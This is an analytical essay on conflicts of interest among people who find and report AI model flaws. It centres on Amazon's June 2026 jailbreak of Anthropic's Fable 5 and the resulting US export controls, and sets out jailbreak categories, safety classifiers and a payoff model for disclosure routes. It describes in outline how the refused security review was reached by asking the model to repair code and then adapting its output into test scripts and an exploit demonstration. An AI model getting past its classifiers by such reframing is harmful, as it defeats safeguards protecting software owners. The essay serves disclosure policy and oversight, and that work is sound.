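# Conflicts of interest among those who find and report flaws in AI models

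## Who finds flaws in AI models, and where an interest can affect the result

A flaw in an AI model is any behaviour of the model or its safeguards that creates a risk the developer meant to prevent. The developer is the company that trained the model and can change it. Its own staff find many flaws, as do academics, hobbyists, government institutes, security firms, investors in the developer, rival developers, and cloud hosts, which run another company's model on their own computers and sell access to it. Many of them stand to gain or lose from what they find. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5, a model developed by Anthropic, after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. Anthropic then suspended Fable 5 for all users.

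People often sort finders by their distance from the developer. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel describe a spectrum from in-house evaluation (first-party) through contracted research (second-party) to research with no contract (third-party). The spectrum is useful, but it measures only independence from the developer. A rival counts as third-party because it has no contract with the developer, yet it profits when the developer's customers leave.

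### Jailbreaks, and why safeguards leak

Longpre and Appel mention flaws as varied as bad mental health advice and intimate imagery of people who never consented to it. The term "jailbreak" is narrower and refers to a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. One of the main safeguards is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that scans a model's inputs and outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

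Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company sets such classifiers. They block requests that are clearly harmful, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifier that should have been blocked, but the request is within the safety margin and very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, and worries developers most.

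Classifiers let some harmful requests through partly because they have to judge a request by its content, and in cybersecurity defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. Finding a weakness in a program is the first step in both repairing it and breaking into it. A developer that makes its classifier stricter stops more attackers but also blocks more legitimate programmers. Wherever it sets the threshold, an attacker can keep rewording a prompt until one version gets through. Anthropic judges that full robustness is "probably impossible" for any AI model, and it relies on several layers of defence so that a single failure does less damage.

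Test results fit that view. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though the effort required changed. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known technique to break one system, while another, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and a new technique. The institute found almost no correlation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. The strength of the safeguards depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into them.

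More recent models are harder to break, but to varying degrees. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000, but it warned that this result did not certify the models as safe. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and other layers have to catch the rest, roughly one request in twelve.

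Without further detail, the news that someone has jailbroken a model could mean that a harmless request got through the safety margin, or that an attacker can get past all of the developer's safeguards. How the public interprets the news depends on the finder's choices.

### A conflict is a situation, bias is an effect

The standard account of conflicts of interest comes from medicine. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, Thompson (1993) distinguished a professional's primary interest, which is the purpose their work ought to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research, from secondary interests, which are other things the professional may want, typically money. He defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which judgement about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary one (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts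 of Interest in Biomedical Research*).

The word "tends" is important there. Thompson (2009) later restated the idea in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, describing circumstances "reasonably believed to create a substantial risk" of undue influence, and stressed that the conflict exists whether or not anybody gives in to it. Bias occurs when somebody does. Suppose an engineer works for a company that owns shares in a developer, finds a flaw in that developer's model, and rates it honestly. The engineer had a conflict of interest but showed no bias. If the engineer had skewed the rating to protect the shares, Thompson would call the episode "the victory of the wrong interest", which is a different and worse offence than a conflict alone.

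Wanting money is not wrong in itself, and having an interest is not enough to create a conflict. According to *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, a conflict also requires that other people rely on the interested party's judgement. A company that tests a competitor's model only to decide whether to buy it therefore has an interest but no conflict. The company does have a conflict once it gives the result to a government that will act on it.

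This account does not fit AI perfectly. Doctors and researchers accept a primary interest when they enter their profession, but a rival developer has made no such commitment. The best reply is probably that reporting a flaw has its own purpose, to reduce the risk to the people the flaw could hurt, and that a finder who asks others to act on a report is asking them to trust that it serves this purpose. But this extends Thompson's idea, and a finder who never claimed to act for the public could reasonably dispute it.

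A finding can be true even when the party reporting it has an interest in the result. Anyone with the prompt and access to the same version of Fable 5 can check whether the prompt gets past the model's classifiers. Anthropic confirmed that Amazon's technique worked and trained a new classifier to block it, but disputed how much the technique mattered.

A finder's interests can matter even when others can check the finding. Thompson considers the medical version of the opposing view ("judge my decision") and answers that most people affected by a decision cannot assess it, that experts may be able to do so only after the damage, and that even sound decisions lose public trust when money is involved. His answer is weaker for jailbreaks in one respect, because a competent team can often rerun a prompt quickly. But it is stronger in another, because rerunning the prompt checks only what the finder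 chose to share and can't reveal which models the finder didn't test or which flaws it withheld.

### Five decisions

Every finder decides where to look, whether to report, whom to tell, how serious to call the flaw, and when to publish. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a 2009 chapter that builds on Thompson's work, holds that undue influence becomes more likely as the secondary interest grows in value, as the relationship grows longer and closer, and as the person has more latitude in deciding. The possible harm grows when the decision gets no independent review. Finders have wide latitude in these five decisions, which get little independent review.

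A finder's choice of where to look is the hardest of its choices to review. Thompson remarks that peer review is a better check on the results of a particular project than on the direction of research as a whole, and the same is true of testing models. AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily for harmful requests outside biology than for biological ones. FAR.AI's estimates for four models differed by a factor of more than 100. A finder that tests only a competitor's model, in the category where safeguards are weakest, can publish only accurate results and still mislead buyers about which model is safer. FAR.AI avoided this problem by running the same attacks on all four models.

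Many people who find flaws never report them. Longpre and Appel attribute this to a lack of infrastructure and legal protection. A developer's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and these terms, read broadly, can put an honest tester in breach. When no report appears, an outsider can't tell whether the finder feared a lawsuit or was protecting an investment.

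A finder that does report a flaw has to choose whom to tell. The developer is the obvious recipient, but a flaw in one model is often present in similar ones, and Longpre and Appel find that some researchers tell only one developer. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center for AI, a third party that would receive reports, pass them on to every affected developer as well as to hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and manage the timing of publication. Finders may also be able to report through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for flaws they report under the developer's terms. Anthropic, for example, has used the platform HackerOne to invite researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in classifiers it had not yet released. According to SC Media, the public bounty for Fable 5 brought in about 100,000 attempts, which produced two task-specific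 jailbreaks and no universal one. The developer decides which flaws earn money, which affects where people look, and Longpre and Appel note that many developers restrict their bounties to security flaws.

A jailbreak's severity rating depends heavily on capability gain, which is what it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. Both the finder and the developer have an interest in how that gain is judged. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reported on a researcher who said he had jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic examined his examples and replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest held only general information from public sources. Anthropic may well have been right, but it also had the most to lose from the opposite answer. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common rating scale for jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026,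 *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

The last decision is when to publish. Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer first, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing. The agreed period of secrecy is called the embargo. Its length matters to everyone with a financial interest in the outcome, because news of a flaw does much less damage once the flaw is fixed. AISI points out that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, cannot patch the copies people already have, so an embargo is much less useful for those models.

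### What each finder gains from each route

A rough expression shows how interests pull on the choice between reporting routes. For one finder and one route:

payoff = F + R + (s × ΔV) + G − L

F is the fee the finder collects, and R is the value to the finder of the gain in reputation. s is the finder's stake, meaning the share of the developer it owns, and is negative for a finder who has bet on the developer's shares falling. ΔV is the change in the developer's value that the route causes. G is what the finder gains from a rival's losses or from sales of its own products. L is the legal risk, calculated as the cost of a lawsuit or a cancelled account multiplied by the chance of it.

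Suppose three finders discover the same jailbreak, and nobody offers them a fee. The dollar amounts in this example are invented. If a finder tells only the developer, the developer fixes the flaw before anyone exploits it, and the developer's value rises by $2 million. If a finder goes through a coordinator and publishes after the fix, some embarrassment costs the developer $4 million. If a finder publishes immediately, the developer loses $100 million.

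The shareholder owns 5% of the developer, and the rival owns none. The rival loses 50 if a quiet repair improves the developer's competing product. It gains new business worth 300 if the flaw is published after a fix, or 3,000 if it is published at once. Immediate publication carries a legal risk of 500 for either company. The unpaid researcher gains a reputation worth 2 by telling only the developer, with a legal risk of 1. Reporting through the coordinator raises the gain to 30 and the risk to 5, and publishing at once raises them to 40 and 35.

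| Finder | Stay silent | Tell the developer only | Coordinator, publish after the fix | Publish at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | 0 | **100** | −200 | −5,500 |
| Rival | 0 | −50 | 300 | **2,500** |
| Unpaid researcher | 0 | 1 | **25** | 5 |

Each of them prefers a different route, although the flaw is the same and all three could describe it truthfully.

Small changes in the numbers can change which option each party prefers. If the developer offers a bounty of more than 24 on condition of silence, the researcher prefers it to going to the coordinator. If the rival's own model has the same flaw, and immediate publication would cost the rival 4,000, its payoff from publishing immediately falls to −1,500 and the coordinator becomes its best choice. The shareholder can also come to prefer silence if repairing the flaw would drive customers away. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable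 5 blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one, and a repair like that can lose customers. If it cost the developer in the example 3,000 in lost business, ΔV for a private report would drop to −1,000, and the shareholder would lose 50 by reporting.

The expression deliberately leaves out the people a jailbreak could hurt, because it counts only secondary interests. It shows which choice those interests favor but can't predict what a particular finder will do, since plenty of finders will accept a worse payoff to do the right thing. The same interests affect the other decisions too. A higher severity rating increases the developer's loss on publication, so the shareholder gains from a low rating and the rival from a high one. The researcher also gains from a high rating, because a critical flaw makes a better conference talk than a minor one.

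## Amazon's report on Fable 5 and the shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, and by Friday night no customer could use either. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stricter safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public, while Mythos 5 went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme through which Anthropic gives selected organisations its strongest hacking-capable models so that they can find and repair flaws in their own software. Amazon had belonged to Glasswing since the programme began in April.

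### From release to withdrawal

Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its release. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the fullest chronology of the affair, Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the findings on a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. The officials urged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks might endanger the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day, described the jailbreak, and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers.

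At least five other companies also called between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. A Reuters report, published by The Straits Times as *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), likewise described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns. Neither outlet named the others, so readers can't tell whether they were Anthropic's customers, its competitors or both.

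A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them running. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on President Trump's instructions to warn him that a letter was coming. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic to get the government's permission before offering either model to anyone abroad or to a foreign national anywhere. US export rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export even if that person is in the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

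Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. Amodei called Lutnick back that night to tell him this. Lutnick answered that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the first round of talks ended on Tuesday without a deal. The company thought it had already dealt with the problem. The same official told Axios that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, and the National Security Agency (NSA) both judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, and that the company then made more. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group, which *Anthropic's AI models are back online after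 a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes as more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The model had been unavailable to the public for more than eighteen days, after less than four days of public use.

### What the report contained

Amazon does not appear to have published its report. It would not confirm to reporters that it had tested Anthropic's models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and received a copy from Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

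According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source programs with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They tried Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, an older and less capable line of Anthropic models. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and the researchers then took several steps by hand to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the paper described no new flaw in real software. In her view, the model had done what defenders need it to do every day, and Anthropic should not want to prevent that.

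Kahn points out in *‘Fix this code’* (2026) that the same steps could also help an attacker find weaknesses in someone else's program. Moussouris accepts that attack and defence overlap but argues that defenders benefit more.

The public descriptions differ most on the most sensitive question, whether Fable 5 wrote code that exploits a flaw. Security researchers call such code a proof of concept and use it to confirm that a flaw is real. Several people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on proofs of concept (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*). Moussouris described test scripts that a person could develop into a proof of concept. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, mentioned only the discovery of a few "previously known, minor vulnerabilities".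 On 30 June Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had itself produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic's first statement therefore left out the part that had most worried Amazon. The omission may be innocent, since Anthropic wrote the statement within hours of receiving the letter and regards such demonstrations as routine. But anyone who relied on the statement would have underestimated the finding.

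Almost nobody has the material needed to rerun Amazon's test, so the best substitute is to look for points on which parties with opposing interests agree. Anthropic confirmed that the bypass worked, though it had strong reasons to deny it, and also confirmed the proof of concept. Those two facts are about as well established as they could be without publication. It is much harder to know how much manual work the technique took, how trivial the flaws were, or whether Amazon ran the same test on any other developer's model. On these points the public has only the accounts of Anthropic and a reader Anthropic chose.

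### Anthropic's retest and the new classifier

Anthropic gave the tasks from Amazon's report to other models, to see whether Fable 5 had offered an attacker anything unusual. Anthropic says that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it names Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For the single exploit demonstration the result was broader, and every model that Anthropic tried could reproduce it:

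| Developer | Models that reproduced the exploit demonstration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, 4.7 and 4.6; Sonnet 4.6; Haiku 4.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.7 |

Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so its presence in the table suggests that the exploit was not difficult. Anthropic didn't publish success rates or attempt counts, and "could produce" may cover a model that succeeded once in twenty tries. Anthropic also ran the test itself and had a lot of money at stake. Still, Amazon and the government both had the report and could have checked the claim against models that Anthropic doesn't control, so a false claim would have been risky. The retest is good evidence that other models could produce what Amazon got out of Fable 5.

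Amazon's report convinced officials that more serious jailbreaks were close, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. The retest does not measure that risk. One official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. Fable 5 is a Mythos-level model behind safeguards. If a few requests can get past those safeguards, the argument goes, later ones might produce something dangerous, even if the first output was unremarkable.

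Anthropic's answer was that its own staff, the US government, AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release, and none had found a universal jailbreak. The company also relied on Fable 5's wide safety margin to absorb minor jailbreaks. The disagreement is about whether a minor jailbreak makes a major one more likely, and Amazon's finding, as Moussouris describes it, can't settle that.

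Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time (CyberScoop printed the figure as 99.9%), but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how much more often. Moussouris had predicted that any repair would make the model worse for defenders, and she was right about that. It is less clear whether the classifier repairs the flaw, because the 99% figure covers only one technique and not the rewordings an attacker would try next.

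When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's system passes it to Opus 4.8, which the company had just found able to identify the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the same exploit. A blocked attacker therefore still reaches a model that can probably carry out the request. This arrangement makes sense if the purpose is to keep people away from Mythos-level abilities, but it does very little to protect against the specific behaviour in Amazon's report.

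### The security experts' letter

Many security professionals thought the government had made a mistake. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works at the startup Corridor, organised an open letter to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, which appeared on 14 June. SC Media counted 126 signatures, including at least 26 from current and former chief security officers, and the total later reached nearly 150. The signatories argued that the jailbreak allowed only secure code review and that GPT-5.5, Kimi and Anthropic's older models could do the same work. They also argued that the order took a tool from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind.

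The letter is weaker evidence about Amazon's report than the number of signatories suggests. Moussouris, who signed it, wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the paper. Stamos had at least talked to technical staff involved in the dispute, and he told Axios that the findings did not look unique to Anthropic's models. The others could vouch only for the general state of the field, which they know well. Even there they went further than Anthropic does, calling Mythos-class models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model.

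Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the export controls, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security startup, objected that most defenders would have no access to Mythos anyway, because Anthropic restricts it to Glasswing members. His objection does not apply to Fable 5, the model most defenders had lost.

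### Where the accounts conflict

Officials gave their account through David Sacks, a White House adviser, and through anonymous quotations, many of them in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic replied in public statements and through its own anonymous sources. The two accounts differ on almost every point that would help assign blame.

| Question | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
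|---|---|---|
| Did the government accept the release? | Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway | The government had advance notice and gave explicit approval |
| When did the government ask for action? | Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company | The call at 1 p.m. was the first warning of a national security threat, and came without details |
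| Would Anthropic fix the flaw? | No, Amodei said it was not serious and refused | The company never refused |
| What lay behind the order? | The jailbreak, and not the earlier dispute with the Pentagon | A misunderstanding about a narrow jailbreak |

Anthropic's complaint that it received no details is accurate, but it knew roughly what the dispute was about. The company said that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. In the same statement, it said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order, and Amazon had already told it about the flaw. But Anthropic did not know what officials had concluded from the report or whether they had other evidence, so it could not respond to their case.

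Whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw depends on what "fix" could have meant that afternoon. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Sacks wrote that the administration asked Amodei to repair the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. No company is likely to train, test and install a new classifier in 90 minutes, so in practice the administration was asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic plainly turned that down. It also told officials that the finding was minor, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking recalled that its opening position was "this is not a real issue". A person close to Anthropic denied to Axios that it had refused to resolve the matter. These accounts are consistent if Amodei declined to withdraw the model and said little about a repair, but nobody has published a record of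 the calls. Anthropic later trained a classifier, but the order was already in force by then, so this doesn't show whether it was willing to repair the flaw beforehand.

The White House may also have acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, attributes this claim to a person familiar with the matter. He could not establish how the White House had learned of this or which group it meant. Anthropic's spokesperson said that officials had never raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak.

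The accounts of Amazon's part are also hard to reconcile. Amazon has said publicly only that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it does not discuss such conversations. That wording suggests that the government approached Amazon, and a source quoted by Politico and relayed by Nolan said that the government had asked the company for feedback on the new model. But the people who spoke to Herrera and Nolan said that Jassy volunteered the finding during a call about something else. Both could be true if an official asked for Amazon's opinion of Fable 5 and Jassy later mentioned the results in passing. All these accounts come from Amazon or from people familiar with its side, and each makes Amazon's action look less deliberate than a planned complaint.

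The department had not published its reasons for the order, so four members of Congress questioned Lutnick on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the people who had prepared them. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had seen the facts and had a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued.

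### The government and the outside reader

The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it received Amazon's warning. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the company is contesting in court. Sacks had accused Anthropic of frightening the public to capture its regulators. He denied that any of this influenced the order.

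Another dispute concerned access to Mythos. Anthropic had shown officials a list of 111 organisations that would get access, then disclosed that it had added about 50 more. One was a telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House says it threatened export controls over that case a couple of weeks before Fable 5 came out, while a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic cut off access without any such threat. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was already pressing for emergency controls before the release. Gizmodo noted that the Post's article disclosed the newspaper's ownership by Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman.

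If the Post is right, Amazon's call gave officials a chance to do what some of them already wanted to do. They did not necessarily act out of spite, because who could use Mythos is a legitimate security concern. But the shutdown would then be weak evidence of how alarming the report was. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once the issue clearly needed attention, but did not say whether it ran them before Lutnick sent the letter.

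Moussouris had less at stake than anyone else who has described the report. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, and she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Any influence from that seat would have favored Lutnick, but she called his order heavy-handed and hasty.

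The weakness in Moussouris's account is that Anthropic chose her to read the report, and a developer that can choose its reader will tend to choose one who is likely to agree with it. She had spent years negotiating export-control exemptions for defensive security work, so anyone who knew her career could have guessed what she would think of this order. This does not make her description wrong, but the public heard from only one well-qualified reader, and not from a second chosen by Amazon or the government. Officials responded by calling her a "radical Democrat", which does not rebut what she wrote about the code.

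### Amazon's five decisions

Amazon's choice of which models to test shaped what followed. The models that Moussouris lists are all Anthropic's. Amazon could try Mythos only because it was a Glasswing member, and most outside testers don't have that access. A test of several developers' models would probably have shown on the first day what Anthropic's retest showed at the end of the month, and officials would have had to decide whether the problem was specific to Anthropic or shared across the industry. Jassy did tell Bessent that every frontier model worried him, but he had evidence only about Anthropic's.

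Amazon also decided to report the finding, and did so fast, but people have argued about whom it told. Telling the developer first was ordinary good practice. Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then took the finding by telephone to Bessent, a cabinet secretary, although CAISI has staff who can test such a claim. The White House shares responsibility, since its officials sent Jassy to Bessent. They had few established alternatives, because the government was still setting up the clearinghouse for vulnerability reports that an executive order of 2 June had called for. Still, busy people drop a technical paper's qualifications when they summarise it to one another. Moussouris thought that officials had simply misread the paper.

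Outsiders do not know how serious Amazon considered the flaw. Axios's sources said the researchers had reached parts of Mythos that posed a national security threat, while Herrera and Nolan wrote more modestly of information that could be useful in a cyberattack. Amazon has not published a severity rating, and the industry had no common scale at the time. Anthropic, Amazon and others began drafting one after the shutdown.

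Amazon never published its findings, but it ended the period of secrecy almost immediately. Anthropic had at most two days between learning of the flaw and Jassy's call to Bessent, and possibly much less, because Kahn could not establish when Amazon first contacted the company. By 15 June, news outlets had reported the outline of the technique. Fable 5 was already offline, so nobody could try the technique on it before Anthropic had a new classifier ready.

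### Can Amazon's motive be read from what it did?

Amazon had conflicting interests. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, and lost those sales while Fable 5 was down. It also develops its own models and supplies computing to the government it warned.

Anthropic's most recent funding round valued it at $965 billion. Suppose, with invented figures, that Amazon owned a tenth of the company and that a shutdown cut Anthropic's value by 1%. Amazon's share of the loss would be $965 million. By the payoff expression in the previous section, the call would pay off only if Amazon gained more than that from rivalry or government goodwill, so sabotage looks unprofitable on these figures.

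But whether Jassy had a motive depends on what he expected, and the government had never before used export controls to stop a public AI model. If he put the chance of such a loss at one in twenty, the expected cost falls to about $48 million, and the goodwill of a customer as large as the US government could plausibly be worth more than that. Herrera and Nolan could not determine whether he foresaw the order, but they thought he almost certainly knew how bad relations were between the administration and Anthropic.

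An investor who cared only about the value of its shares would normally have told Anthropic and no one else. Jassy's calls are evidence against that motive, though such an investor might also prefer an early scare to a major attack later traced to Fable 5. A competitor trying to damage Anthropic would be unlikely to give it a chance to fix the flaw first, or to tell Bessent that other developers' models were just as worrying. But no one in the country was better placed to hurt Anthropic than this administration, and the remark about other developers is known only from people familiar with Amazon.

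Two further motives fit the facts equally well. Amazon may have wanted to look dependable to the government as a supplier, or it may have feared what attackers might do with Fable 5. Either motive would have led it to tell the developer, then the officials, and then decline to discuss the finding. Amazon's conduct makes pure self-interest as a shareholder and pure hostility as a rival somewhat less likely, but it doesn't show which of the other two motives was at work, and Jassy may well have had both.

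Other evidence could help tell them apart, such as who ordered the tests and when, whether the researchers ran the same tests on Amazon's own models, and whether anyone responsible for the Anthropic investment or for government sales had a say in the decision to call. Amazon has this information, but its stated policy is not to share the details of such discussions.

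## Investors, cloud hosts and short sellers as finders

Amazon's motive is hard to read partly because it owns shares in Anthropic, has lent it money, rents it computers and sells its models, and news of a flaw affects each of these interests differently. Google and Microsoft are in similar positions. A short seller's position is simpler. It profits when a share price falls, so it wants nearly the opposite of what a shareholder wants.

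### What a public flaw costs or earns each holder

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and buys them back later to return them. If the price has dropped, the seller keeps the difference. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. In a hypothetical case, news of a flaw lowers the price by 5%, to $78.85.

| Position | Effect of the news |
|---|---|
| Owner of 1 million shares | Loses $4.15 million |
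| Short seller of 1 million shares | Gains $4.15 million, less the cost of borrowing them |
| Holder of notes convertible into 1 million shares | Loses about $4.15 million |
| Ordinary lender | Loses nothing unless the developer can't repay |
| Supplier with a fixed contract | Loses nothing unless the developer can't pay |
| Host that earns a fee on each sale | Loses fees for as long as customers stay away |

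A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a price set in advance. It is usually safer than owning shares, but Amazon's notes convert at very low prices, about $2.09 or $5.05 a share depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). For every $5.05 it lent at the higher price, Amazon can take a share worth $83 or ask for its $5.05 back. Repayment is the better option only if the share price falls by more than 94%. In any smaller fall, the notes lose value just as shares do.

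An ordinary lender or supplier cares much less about embarrassment to the developer than a shareholder does. A 5% fall in the share price costs them nothing, but they lose heavily if a flaw leads to a disaster that ruins the developer. So they have some reason to want a dangerous flaw fixed even when the news would hurt shareholders. That incentive is limited, because a supplier also hopes to sell the developer more next year.

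A short seller earns nothing from reporting a flaw privately. The profit comes from publishing it, and is larger if the developer has no warning and no fix ready. In the payoff expression given earlier, *s* is negative, so the short seller gains from the outcome that hurts users most, a serious flaw that is widely known and unrepaired. The best argument for tolerating this is that shareholders and developers are tempted to keep flaws quiet, while a short seller will pay to find them.

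### Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's stakes

Anthropic's final prospectus put Amazon's share of the company at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). All three big cloud companies also have long contracts to supply Anthropic with computing. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, took the contracts' minimum amounts from an amended version of the filing. Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the hosts deliver it.

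| Host | Stake in Anthropic at listing | Anthropic's minimum spending with the host | Where the host sells Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6%, worth about $161 billion | $110.0 billion, to 2036 | Bedrock |
| Google | 13.4%, worth about $147 billion | $121.3 billion, to 2033 | Vertex AI |
| Microsoft | Much smaller: up to $5 billion pledged in November 2025, plus shares bought at listing | $44.9 billion, to 2033 | Azure |

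Rijo (2026) reports the Microsoft pledge in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. Microsoft also joined a group of suppliers that bought $26 billion of non-voting shares at the listing price. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, so Microsoft and four others shared the remaining $6 billion.

Amazon has more at risk than its 14.6% stake in Anthropic suggests, because it has converted only some of its notes. Converting the rest would raise its stake to 23.6%, and the extra shares would be worth roughly $128 billion. The notes can convert only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12%, and Amazon chose not to waive that cap for the listing. The cap does little to protect Amazon from bad news, because the value of the unconverted notes follows the share price.

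Amazon is also a lender. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describe a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity and expires thirty months after the listing, along with an option for Amazon to invest up to $5 billion more.

The equity is by far the largest of these interests. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its Anthropic notes and preferred shares at $238.7 billion at the end of September. That is more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon over ten years. The promised spending averages about 1.5% of Amazon's revenue a year. A fall in Anthropic's value would therefore hurt Amazon far more than losing Anthropic as a computing customer.

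These figures also improve on the rough calculation above for June 2026, which supposed that Amazon owned a tenth of Anthropic. In early June, Fortune (2026) reported estimates that Amazon's percentage stake was in the mid-to-high teens, worth $135 billion to $160 billion. A 1% fall in the stake's value would have cost Amazon about $1.35 billion to $1.6 billion. If Andy Jassy thought there was a one-in-twenty chance that his calls to officials would cause such a fall, the expected cost was $68 million to $80 million, against $48 million in the earlier example. A purely selfish reason for calling is therefore a little harder to find, but still possible.

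Amazon has money in Anthropic's main competitor as well. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Amazon would invest $50 billion in it, $15 billion at first and the rest when certain conditions were met. Microsoft's ties to OpenAI are older, and it had put in $13.75 billion by October 2024. For an investor in both developers, the stake term in the payoff expression has two parts:

(s₁ × ΔV₁) + (s₂ × ΔV₂)

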